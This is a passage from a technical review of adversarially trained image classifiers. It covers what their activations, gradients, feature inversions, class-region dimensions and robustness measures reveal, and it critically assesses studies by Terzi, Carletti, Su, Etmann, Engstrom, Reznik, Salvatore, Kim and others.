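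KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, so the left side is the largest change in the representation that an attack can cause. On the right, λ₁ is the representation's sensitivity to the image direction that affects it most. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity by keeping the left side small. Training on random noise of the same length is a much weaker constraint, because the noise spreads over all directions and so penalises only the average sensitivity. If a CIFAR-10 network responded to just one of the 3,072 directions, random noise would on average cause 1/3,072 of the response that an attack could cause.

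An image can be recovered from the features of an adversarially trained network despite the network's lower Fisher information. Terzi and colleagues started from noise and adjusted it until its features matched those of a given photograph. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the result resembled the photograph. They explain this by distinguishing the information that a representation contains from the information that the classifier uses. To estimate how much information the classifier uses, they add noise to the weights, with the most noise on the weights that matter least to the training loss. Details of the image that this noise erases cannot matter much to the predictions.

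If the unused information is present, a new last layer should be able to use it for other tasks. Terzi and colleagues tested this by retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 and the normalisation before it. Features from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached 58.34% accuracy on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, compared with 36.60% for standard features. On MNIST, the figures were 88.11% and 64.17%. Standard features did better when the new task resembled the old one. For example, standard features learned on CIFAR-100 reached 80.18% on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.47% for adversarially trained features. Retraining the whole network removed nearly all of these differences.

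Terzi and colleagues also prove that a linear layer cannot increase the total Fisher information, and conclude that any linear classifier built on robust features must be robust. The retraining results of Carletti and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, contradict this conclusion but not the theorem. Under the theorem, a new classifier can be at most as sensitive as all the features combined. The original classifier can be far less sensitive than this because it mostly ignores the sensitive features, so a retrained one can be more fragile without exceeding the limit.

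### Colour

Carletti and colleagues think that a network with less effective capacity has to rely on simple features, and they examined one of these, colour. In their first test, they replaced every pixel of an image with the image's average colour, which removes all shape and texture. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the standard network classified 8.00% of these images correctly, while networks with budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 reached 16.66%, 15.57% and 17.57%. On CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%, accuracy rose from 1.08% for the standard network to 2.76% at a budget of 2.

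On ImageNet, every network scored below half a percent. A ResNet-50 went from 0.264% with standard training to 0.428% at a budget of 5, or about 80 more correct answers on 50,000 images. The same adversarially trained network classifies 56.13% of ordinary images correctly, so average colour alone accounts for very little of its accuracy. A uniformly coloured square is unlike any photograph in the training set, so the test is weak evidence of how much these networks rely on colour in ordinary images.

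The second test added a coloured frame to each image. On ImageNet, a frame 5 pixels wide covers less than 9% of the image, but it lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks more than twice as much as that of standard ones. Their accuracy also depended more on the frame's colour. The frame's long straight edges may also contribute, since sensitivity to edges would fit the shape bias that other studies report. Carletti and colleagues also arranged four copies of each image in a grid, which introduces no new colours. Adversarially trained networks again lost more accuracy than standard ones, possibly because they rely on the main object being near the centre.

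### Gates and overlap between classes

A ReLU works like a gate that is open when its input is positive and closed otherwise. In *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) studied these gates in a type of network that makes them easier to analyse. Its feature network is entirely linear and determines which gates are open, and its value network computes the prediction through the open gates. Because the feature network is linear, each gate in a fully connected version corresponds to a hyperplane in the space of images, a flat boundary with the gate open on one side and closed on the other. An attack can change the prediction only through the feature network.

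Rao and colleagues trained networks with four fully connected layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. After adversarial training, many hyperplanes lie farther from the images, and PGD pushes fewer images across them. On MNIST, the median distance between the images and a hyperplane reaches roughly 3.5 in the adversarially trained network and 0.9 in the standard one. Disabling the gates whose hyperplanes have the largest median distances sharply lowers both the clean and the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network.

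Euclidean distance is an imperfect guide to the effect of an ℓ∞ attack. If a hyperplane depends equally on s pixels, an attack with a budget of 0.3 can move an image up to 0.3√s towards it. The attack cannot cover a distance of 3.5 if s is below about 136, but it can cover up to 8.4 if the hyperplane depends equally on all 784 pixels. The fully connected network is also a poor classifier after adversarial training, with a clean accuracy of 66.4% on MNIST, compared with 97.7% after standard training. A convolutional version does much better, with 97.5% clean accuracy and 78.9% under PGD.

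In Rao and colleagues' convolutional MNIST network, adversarial training increases the overlap between the active gates of different classes on clean images but limits how much an attack can add. For the digits 0 and 1, the overlap on clean images is 59.7% after standard training and 66.2% after adversarial training, where 100% means identical use. Under attack, it rises to 78.1% in the standard network but only to 70.2% in the adversarially trained one. One exception to this limit is the digits 2 and 3, for which an attack adds 1.7 points in the standard network and 2.2 in the adversarially trained one. These results support a narrower claim than Rao and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training creates distinct, non-overlapping sets of active gates for different classes.

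Rao and colleagues trained fully connected networks to tell two digits apart. In all six MNIST pairs that they list, the classes also overlap more on clean images after adversarial training. The always-active maps that Carletti and colleagues counted would have this effect, because a map that is active for every image is active for every class. Terzi and colleagues likewise found that the classes mix more in two-dimensional plots of last-layer features as the training budget grows.

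### Neural collapse

A different kind of pattern appears in the last hidden layer when training continues after a network already classifies every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured it in three families of convolutional networks on seven datasets. The features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre μ and spread out as widely as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, as seen from the centre, approaches

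$$\cos(\mu_c-\mu,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu)\rightarrow-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between any two is 120 degrees. With ten, they form a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle or tetrahedron, and the angle is 96.4 degrees. The weight vectors of the last layer line up with the class means, so the network in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest. *Neural Collapse*, a review by Kothapalli (2022), measures the shrinkage as the ratio of the spread of features within classes to the spread of the class means. This ratio falls to zero when the collapse is complete.

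A simplex separates the classes as much as possible, which can help a network resist attacks only if small changes to the image cause small changes to the features. Papyan and colleagues reported that robustness improved as the collapse progressed. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks disrupt the simplex. They trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet for 400 epochs to reach the collapsed state.

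In the standard networks, random noise of similar size to the attack hardly affects the simplex. PGD at 8/255 lowers accuracy to zero with perturbations too small to notice, and the attacked images no longer form a simplex when grouped by their true class. Grouping them by predicted class shows that the attack moves an image's features from the mean of its own class to near the mean of another, which Su and colleagues call cluster leaping. They also ran a targeted attack that made the network mistake each class for the next one on the list. The attacked images then formed nearly the same simplex with the classes shifted by one, although they were more spread out and the class means were no longer equally far from the centre.

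The damage from an attack builds up with depth. In the early layers of a standard network, attacked images cluster about as well as clean ones. Assigning each image to the nearest class mean in one of these layers gives about 40% accuracy on attacked images, all of which the full network misclassifies. The attack targeted the network's final output, so this result does not show that the early layers are robust. An attack aimed at the early-layer classifier could lower its accuracy much further.

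### Collapse with and without adversarial training's usual loss

Adversarial training makes the activations of both clean and attacked training images collapse. Each set forms a simplex, and the two simplices coincide. Attacked images therefore stay near the mean of their own class, though they are more spread out than clean ones. Su and colleagues also trained with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 and found intermediate results, as one would expect if the training objective causes the pattern.

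These results apply to training images, which the networks classify perfectly even under attack. On attacked test images, robust accuracy is below 40% and the features do not form a simplex. Late in training, robust accuracy on the test set even rises while the class means move further from a simplex. The matching simplices therefore describe how the networks fit images they have memorised. Bai and colleagues found that attacks tend to make networks mistake one animal for another. This is compatible with the simplices, even though all classes in a perfect simplex are equally far apart, because similar classes can still lie close together for images whose features have not collapsed.

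Su and colleagues trained networks with TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on output changes. They used β = 6 and trained until both terms of the loss were close to zero. On all three datasets, these networks resist attacks but do not collapse. Their measures of collapse are roughly ten times further from zero than after adversarial training, on both clean and attacked training images, and the class means do not approach a simplex.

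Robustness therefore does not require collapse. Collapse on clean images is also not sufficient for robustness, since standard networks have it and still misclassify every attacked image. Collapse on attacked images could still help where it occurs, but these experiments cannot show whether it does, because it occurs only on images that the network has already learned to classify correctly under attack.

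All of these measurements come from convolutional or fully connected networks. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate them through attention. Carletti and colleagues left them to future work, and a literature search found no comparable measurements for adversarially trained ones. Theoretical work such as *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the study of collapse to transformers, but *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports no direct sign of it in the fully connected layers inside transformer blocks. It is therefore unknown whether any of these activation patterns hold for the vision transformers that Wu and colleagues found to rival the best convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

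## Patterns in what the model responds to in an image

The gradient that PGD follows gives more direct evidence than activations do of which pixels drive a network's prediction. Researchers display this input gradient, or the input gradient of a class score, as a picture called a saliency map, in which the pixels with the largest derivatives stand out. In adversarially trained networks, the saliency map often resembles the object in the photograph. This is the best-known difference between adversarially trained and standard networks, and it has led some researchers to argue that adversarial training makes networks see more like people do.

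### Gradients that resemble the object

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The gradients look like noise in the standard networks but follow edges and other visible parts of the object in the adversarially trained ones. To display the gradients for the photographs, the paper only clips extreme values and rescales the rest, whereas earlier work needed elaborate techniques to get recognisable pictures from standard networks. The rescaling removes differences in the gradients' overall size, so the pictures show only where the gradients are relatively large.

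A gradient describes the effect of only a very small step, so Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training to see where many steps lead. On the reduced ImageNet, they used perturbations of length 40 on networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, changes each colour value by about a tenth of its range. The standard network's adversarial examples looked like noisy copies of the original. The adversarially trained networks' examples took on features of another class, and many could pass for pictures of that class. Gradually blending the original into one of these examples also gave plausible intermediate images.

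These pictures are some evidence against gradient masking, since a gradient that misled the attack would be unlikely to produce a coherent image of another class. Tsipras and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that small perturbations do not change what a person sees, so a network trained to ignore them shares this insensitivity with human vision. But they call their experiments exploratory, and their evidence is pictures that they judged by eye.

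### Measuring the alignment

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced this judgement with a number. They start from a linear classifier with two classes and the score Ψ(x) = x·z. Its gradient is z at every image. The Euclidean distance from an image x to the nearest point where the prediction changes is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{|x\cdot z|}{\|z\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\varphi|$$

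where φ is the angle between the image and the gradient. The more closely the gradient lines up with the image, the further an attacker has to move the image. For a general classifier, they define the alignment as the same quantity with the gradient of the predicted class's score in place of z:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla\Psi(x)|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}$$

For example, an image with two pixels, (3, 4), has length 5. If z points along the first pixel, alignment and distance are both 3. If z points in the direction (3, 4), both are 5, the largest possible value, and the saliency map is a copy of the image.

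A constant term breaks this equality. Let z be (0.6, 0.8), which points in the direction (3, 4), and subtract 4 from the score. The score of the same image falls from 5 to 1, so a perturbation of length 1 now reaches the boundary, while the alignment is still 5. Deep networks have many such constants, the biases of their layers. Etmann and colleagues prove that each class score of a ReLU network splits into two parts:

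$$\Psi(x)=x\cdot\nabla_x\Psi(x)+\sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial\Psi(x)}{\partial b_k}$$

The first part behaves like a linear classifier, and the second collects the contributions of the biases b_k. From this split they derive a bound on the distance to the boundary:

$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\alpha^{\dagger}(x)+\frac{|\beta^{\dagger}|}{\|g^{\dagger}\|}$$

Here g† is the gradient of the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its closest competitor, α† is the alignment computed with g†, and β† is the difference between the two classes' bias parts. The distance on the left, ρ̃, is estimated by treating the network as linear around the image.

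Besides the biases, two things weaken the link between alignment and robustness in a deep network. A saliency map usually shows the gradient of one class score, while the decision boundary depends on the difference between two. The network is also linear only in a small region around each image, although in the experiments ρ̃ correlated closely with the distances found by a strong attack. If both terms on the right of the bound are small, the image must be easy to attack, but high alignment is compatible with any degree of robustness. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) tested the separate question of whether aligned gradients produce robustness, by training models to have them.

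Etmann and colleagues trained their networks with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient instead of adversarial training. They varied the penalty's strength to obtain 16 MNIST networks and several versions of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. On both datasets, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the nearest adversarial example, though on MNIST it levelled off among the most robust networks.

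Among individual MNIST images, those with higher alignment were also harder to attack. On ImageNet, alignment and robustness had no visible correlation within a network, so a clear saliency map for one photograph does not show that the photograph is hard to attack. The product of image and gradient was also negative about as often as positive on ImageNet, which means that the gradient correlated with the photographic negative in roughly half of the photographs. The alignment score does not show this because its formula takes the absolute value of the product.

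The bound helps explain the difference between the datasets. As the ImageNet networks became more robust, the alignment term's share of the right-hand side rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty made these networks more linear, which would both strengthen the link and raise the alignment. On MNIST, the alignment term dominated at first, but the bias term's share began to grow at about the point where the alignment stopped rising.

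Alignment is also an imperfect measure of what a person would recognise. A black pixel with the value 0 adds nothing to the product, even if the classifier relies on that pixel being black. Coding black as −1 and white as 1, with a matching change to the first layer, would change the alignment but leave every prediction the same. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) instead compares gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more probable. On CIFAR-10, this similarity rises with robustness, peaks at an intermediate level and then falls. The paper attributes this pattern to robustness against perturbations that lead away from realistic images.

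### The same pattern under randomised smoothing

The gradient-penalty networks already show that the pattern is not peculiar to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with another defence, randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's outputs:

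$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\eta)\right]$$

The average changes slowly as the image changes, so one can compute an ℓ2 distance within which the smoothed prediction stays constant. Adversarial training offers no such guarantee for large networks.

Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with added noise (σ = 0.5), without an adversary. They then used PGD to alter images towards a chosen class, with a perturbation of length 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The images took on coherent features of the chosen class, as they did for an adversarially trained network but not for a standard one. When they started from random images with the average colours and rough structure of a class, the same procedure produced recognisable objects, though often with a faulty overall layout. For example, one picture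 of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

At a noise level of σ = 0.25, PGD tends to scatter small features of the class across the image, while at σ = 1 it tends to produce a single object. A larger σ also makes the classifier more robust and less accurate, so the pattern changes with robustness within this one method.

Some of this effect may come from averaging rather than from what the network learned. The gradient of a smoothed classifier is the average of the gradients at many noisy copies of the image, and researchers already use this average to get clearer saliency maps from standard networks. Applying smoothing with the same σ to a network trained only on clean images would show how much the averaging contributes. Training on noise may have its own effect, since *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a gradient-alignment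 objective from the loss on noisy images.

### Recovering an image from its features

Gradients of a class score involve only a few numbers per image. The last hidden layer has hundreds or thousands of features, and Terzi and colleagues could recover a photograph from those of an adversarially trained network. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, had earlier compared both kinds of network in this way. They took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, and changed the source until its features R matched those of the target:

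$$\min_{\delta}\ \|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

In a standard ResNet-50, changing a source image until its features nearly match those of a target image produces an image that still looks like the source. In a ResNet-50 trained adversarially under ℓ2, the same search produces an image that looks like the target, whichever source image it starts from.

Gradients help explain why an image can be changed to raise a feature of a standard network without drawing anything a person would notice. Suppose a feature rises by 10 for each unit of change along a noise-like direction and by 1 for each unit along a direction that draws a visible edge. The smallest perturbation that raises the feature by 5 has a length of about 0.5 and is almost entirely noise. If the noise-like direction had no effect, the same rise would require 5 units of change along the edge direction.

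The effect extends well beyond the perturbations covered in adversarial training, so it does more than restate that the trained networks resist small perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by limiting the length of δ. The standard network's features could be brought close to the target's without moving far from the source. For the adversarially trained network, the match stayed poor until the limit was much larger than the training budget. Even under a tight limit, some features of the target became visible in the source.

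The inversion also worked for photographs of classes missing from the training set and for artificial patterns. Engstrom and colleagues then stopped matching a target and instead increased one feature at a time. In the adversarially trained network, each feature tended to produce the same recognisable visual element from different starting images, and that element also appeared in the test images that activated the feature most. The standard network's results were mostly meaningless to people. Easier inversion may also expose training data. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) report in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that attacks adapted to each defence recover training faces more successfully from more robust classifiers.

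Standard features may still contain the information in the photograph. Many images have matching features, and in a standard network the search finds one near its starting point. A method restricted to realistic images might find a better reconstruction.

### Shapes, textures and fine detail

The gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges, which suggests that these networks rely on the outlines of objects. That would be a substantial change from standard ImageNet networks, which Geirhos and colleagues (2019) reported are biased towards texture, such as the look of fur. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2021) looked for the shapes directly by searching for a small set of pixels that, when pasted onto images of other classes, makes a network predict a given class.

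The search combines two images, a canvas x_c that supplies the pixels and an image x_n from another class:

$$\tilde x=m\,x_c+(1-m)\,x_n$$

The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. The search adjusts the mask to raise the probability of the target class across many images x_n, while a penalty on the sum of the mask's values keeps the pattern small. The final step keeps only the positions with the highest values. A pattern covering 5% of a CIFAR-10 image has about 51 of the 1,024 pixels.

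Zhao and colleagues measure a pattern's predictive power by pasting it onto images from other classes. They take the share of these images that the network assigns to the target class and divide it by the network's accuracy on real images of that class. In standard ResNet-50 networks, patterns covering 5% of the image have a predictive power of about 60%. Standard networks therefore respond strongly to some shapes too, although a pasted pattern may also change the prediction by covering part of the other object.

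On CIFAR-10, patterns covering 10% of the image have simpler shapes, larger connected regions and less background noise for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the standard network. Zhao and colleagues also used standard training on two altered versions of CIFAR-10 from earlier work. Training on the version that retains mainly non-robust features, which predict the label but fail under attack, gave patterns that were mostly background noise. The patterns were cleaner with the version that retains mainly robust features, but some were incomplete, such as a deer pattern that lacks the body.

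This comparison relies on pictures, and the method favours shapes because it chooses pixel positions but takes the colours from the canvas, and a hundred pixels can show little texture. The results support the claim that adversarial training simplifies the shapes a network responds to. They are weaker evidence that it shifts a network from texture to shape. Testing that would require images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

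Adversarial training can be expected to discourage the use of texture, which consists largely of fine detail, or high spatial frequencies. On a CIFAR-10 image, a wave pattern with a typical deviation of 0.009, or 2.3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, has a Euclidean length of 0.5. This is the usual ℓ2 budget, so an attacker can erase any single wave up to that strength, whatever its frequency. Fine detail is easier to erase because photographs have most of their contrast in low frequencies. The shift from scattered features to whole objects under stronger smoothing fits this argument. But the evidence from first-layer filters is mixed, and the argument leaves out how useful each frequency is for telling the classes apart.

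### Comparison with human judgements

A network can have recognisable gradients and reconstructions without classifying images as people do. A more demanding test uses controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two networks confidently disagree about them. People classify the same images, and their answers show which network is closer to human judgement.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte applied this test to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in 2020, as Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. When a standard network and an adversarially trained one disagreed, people's judgments tended to match the adversarially trained network's. People often could not recognise anything in the images on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed. Such images show a difference from human vision, but they are a poor test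 of a network's boundary between two classes, because the network is never trained to handle images that contain neither.

Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among images from BigGAN, a network that generates photograph-like pictures from random numbers. For each image, they chose two classifiers and a different target class for each, then adjusted BigGAN's input until both classifiers gave their targets high probabilities. The search tries many inputs and shifts towards the more successful ones. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort its results.

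The experiment used four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. There were three images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people each judged 168 images by choosing between the two target classes, which gave ten judgements per image.

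Each of the four classifiers matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of the human choices on images made to have it disagree with another classifier, where guessing would match 50%. Ten people saw each image, and the majority choice of nine matched the tenth person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers stayed near 50% even on images that all ten people classified the same way.

The design guarantees an average of about 50%, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and every human choice matches exactly one of them. None of the four classifiers stood out, which is informative because the test could have identified one that was much closer to people than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's scores, that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices.

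Images made with other classifiers give a better estimate of overall agreement. On these images, the four classifiers matched 64.6% to 72.0% of human choices. Another 17 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, which had no part in making the images, averaged 67.3%. Two people agreed on 81.3% of the same judgements, so ordinary differences between people don't fully explain the gap.

The experiment included no standard network, so it cannot show how much adversarial training helps. The evidence that it helps is the 2020 result on small images, in which people sided with the adversarially trained network. The two findings are compatible because a network can be closer to human judgement than a standard one and still place many class boundaries differently from people. Adversarial training constrains predictions only within a small distance of the training images, and BigGAN's images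 can lie far outside that region. PGD may also turn a photograph into a recognisable lion even if the network and a person place the boundary between lions and dogs differently.

Among the 17 additional classifiers, agreement with the participants did not correlate significantly with robustness, clean accuracy or network size. Robustness, measured as accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, ranged from 42.3% to 64.4%. All 17 were trained for the same norm and ranked near the top of the leaderboard, so agreement and robustness could still be related across a wider range of robustness.

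## Whether the patterns track robustness across many models

The evidence for most of the patterns described so far comes from comparing standard and adversarially trained networks or, as with the redundancy of feature maps, from a trend with the training budget. To see whether a pattern also tracks robust accuracy, researchers have compared many networks by the shape of their class regions, their margins, their gradients, the flatness of their loss, and their similarity to one another.

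### The dimension of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class c:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

Here p(c|x) is the network's probability for class c, and D is the number of colour values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The set is drawn from every possible combination of colour values, so even a noise pattern belongs to the cat region if the network gives "cat" a probability above 0.9. On their hypothesis, a region that extends in almost every direction passes close to every image, so a small perturbation can move any image into it. More robust networks should therefore have regions that extend in fewer directions.

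To sample a region, they start from an image of random colour values, move it a step along the gradient of log p(c|x), and reset any value outside the valid range to the edge of that range. They repeat this until the probability exceeds 0.9. The procedure resembles PGD without a perturbation budget. From up to a million such samples they compute the participation ratio:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

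The λ_j are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, which give the variance along D perpendicular directions. If three directions each have variance 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. With variances of 4, 1 and 1 it is 36/18 = 2, and with 4, 0 and 0 it is 1.

The standard CIFAR-10 network has a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072. The most robust of the 18 networks average about 250 across the ten classes, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. A second estimate, which uses the distances between neighbouring samples, also puts robust networks between standard ones and photographs. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 fills more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the number again falls as robust accuracy rises.

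The relation between the dimension of class regions and robust accuracy is far from proportional. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the class regions range from 1,397 dimensions (dog) to 3,016 (frog), and the frog region has nearly as many dimensions as a standard network's. The dog region has 307 dimensions in a network with 60.04% robust accuracy and 133 in one with 71.07%. A network can therefore resist attacks on two-fifths of the test images even if some of its class regions are not low-dimensional.

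### What the participation ratio measures

Strictly speaking, each of these regions has 3,072 dimensions, because a network's probabilities change continuously and an image well inside a region can change slightly in any direction and stay inside. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary across directions, which depends on how the search finds them.

The search starts from noise, which varies equally in all directions. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the standard network's result. A standard network reaches 90% confidence after only a small change to the noise, so its samples are still nearly noise. A robust network requires a larger change, so the class can shape the samples more. The participation ratio may therefore largely reflect how far the search moved.

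This weakens a second finding, that regions with fewer dimensions lie further from random images, because the two quantities are not independent. A control experiment with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, gives further reason for doubt. CLIP's region for a string of random letters had as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

The threshold of 0.9 is another difficulty because it lies below the usual confidence of standard networks but well above the 60 to 70% typical of robust ones. Halving all the class scores of a two-class network changes no predictions, so clean and robust accuracy stay the same. But an image now reaches a probability of 0.9 only if its probability was at least 0.988 before, so the region shrinks and the search has to travel further. Some of the drop in dimension could therefore reflect lower confidence. Salvatore and colleagues use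 0.9 for all the CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.8 for all the ImageNet ones, so we cannot tell from their results how much the threshold matters. Matching the threshold to each network's usual confidence would help to settle this.

An attack succeeds as soon as a wrong class has the highest score, which can happen far below 90% confidence. The distance from random noise to the regions with the fewest dimensions is about 24.5 (the squared distance is about 600). An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, but such perturbations make even the best CIFAR-10 networks misclassify about a quarter of the test images. The nearest mistake must therefore be much closer than the region of confident mistakes.

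To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues analyse a toy model in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\right\}^2$$

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For the radii they chose, the second term is zero below about 2,200 dimensions. The first term is 2 at 3,060 dimensions, 470 at 250 and 510 at 10. Reducing the dimension from 3,060 to 250 therefore accounts for nearly all of the possible gain, and a further reduction to 10 would increase the distance by only about 4%. This is hard to square with their view that the remaining excess of dimensions explains why the most robust networks still fail.

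The sampling also varied between networks. Some, mostly robust ones, needed added noise or momentum in the search, and the search failed for one class in each of two networks. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with gradient masking because sampling them would have taken much more computation. The remaining networks do show the trend, and some samples from the most robust ones are recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, but the trend is weaker evidence that dimension makes a network robust.

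### Margins and gradients in 1,344 networks

The 18 networks differ in architecture, training data and much else. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, could control for such differences because they trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks themselves. They varied the architecture, the training objective (standard, adversarial training, TRADES or a related method called MART), the number of attack steps (one or ten), the optimiser, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping, which ends training before robustness declines. All the tests used ten steps of PGD at 8/255, because AutoAttack would have taken at least a year.

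Kim and colleagues focus on the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. Some networks reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but none exceeds 65% on the test images. A standard network that fails on every attacked image in both sets has a gap of zero, so a small gap does not show that a network is robust. They therefore also report correlations with robust accuracy on the test images.

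They use Kendall's rank correlation τ. For every pair of networks, they check whether the network with the higher value of a measure also has the larger gap. If it does in 75% of the pairs and the reverse holds in 25%, τ is 0.5. To control for a setting, they compute τ separately for each group of networks with the same value of that setting and average the results.

They compute all the measures on training images:

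- The margin under attack is the probability of the true class minus that of its strongest competitor.
- The input gradient is measured by its length on clean images.
- Output change is the divergence between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images.
- Boundary thickness is the distance over which the prediction shifts from one class to another.
- Average-case sharpness is the rise in the loss under attack after random changes to the weights.
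- Worst-case sharpness is the rise in the clean loss after the most harmful small change to the weights.

| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, same objective | Gap, same number of steps | Gap, similar loss under attack | Test robust accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin under attack | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Input gradient | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.31 | −0.35 | −0.17 |
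| Output change | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.45 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Average-case sharpness | −0.36 | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.42 |
| Worst-case sharpness | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.12 | 0.18 |

The margin has the highest correlation with the gap, but much of that correlation follows from how the two are defined. A network with large margins on attacked training images has high robust accuracy on those images, and that accuracy is one of the two numbers used to calculate the gap. When Kim and colleagues compare only networks with a similar training loss under attack, the correlation drops to 0.13. Output change and average-case sharpness lose most of their correlation with the gap when the number of attack steps is fixed. They probably reflect the difference between one-step and ten-step networks more than differences within each group.

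The length of the input gradient keeps its correlation best. Longer gradients go with a smaller gap, which is surprising because many defences work by shortening them. The explanation may be that a network that has memorised its training images predicts their labels with high confidence, which shortens the loss gradient. Short gradients on training images could therefore be a symptom of memorisation. Gradient length is a poor guide to robustness itself, since its correlation with test robust accuracy is only −0.17.

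Including non-robust networks distorts some of these correlations. One flatness measure is the size of the random weight change that raises a network's error on attacked images by 0.1. Its correlation with the gap is 0.59 across all networks but 0.26 among those with a low training loss under attack, because it mainly separates robust from non-robust networks. For other measures, including non-robust networks weakens the correlation. Among only the networks with a low training loss under attack, the correlation changes from −0.02 to −0.50 for boundary thickness and from −0.42 to −0.63 for the input gradient.

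Measures of weight size depend on the architecture. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms correlates with the gap at 0.18 across all networks and at 0.37 within a single architecture. Larger networks have larger products whether or not they generalise well, which is a reason to distrust comparisons of weight size between architectures.

These measures do not predict robust accuracy well. Kim and colleagues fitted linear regressions on the training loss under attack plus one other measure, again using only networks where that loss was low. The regressions explained 86 to 91% of the variance in the gap but only 4 to 48% of the variance in test robust accuracy. Across more than 100 RobustBench models, most margin measures and the input gradient again correlated with the gap on all three datasets.

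*Position* (2025), which examines measures of this kind in ordinary training, argues that a measure that captures what drives performance should be as stable as performance under modest changes to network size, optimiser or stopping point. It finds that many measures are less stable than that.

### Flat minima

Average-case sharpness comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The loss on test images differs somewhat from the loss on training images, so weights at the bottom of a narrow valley for one may lie on a steep slope for the other. Their measure averages the following quantity over images:

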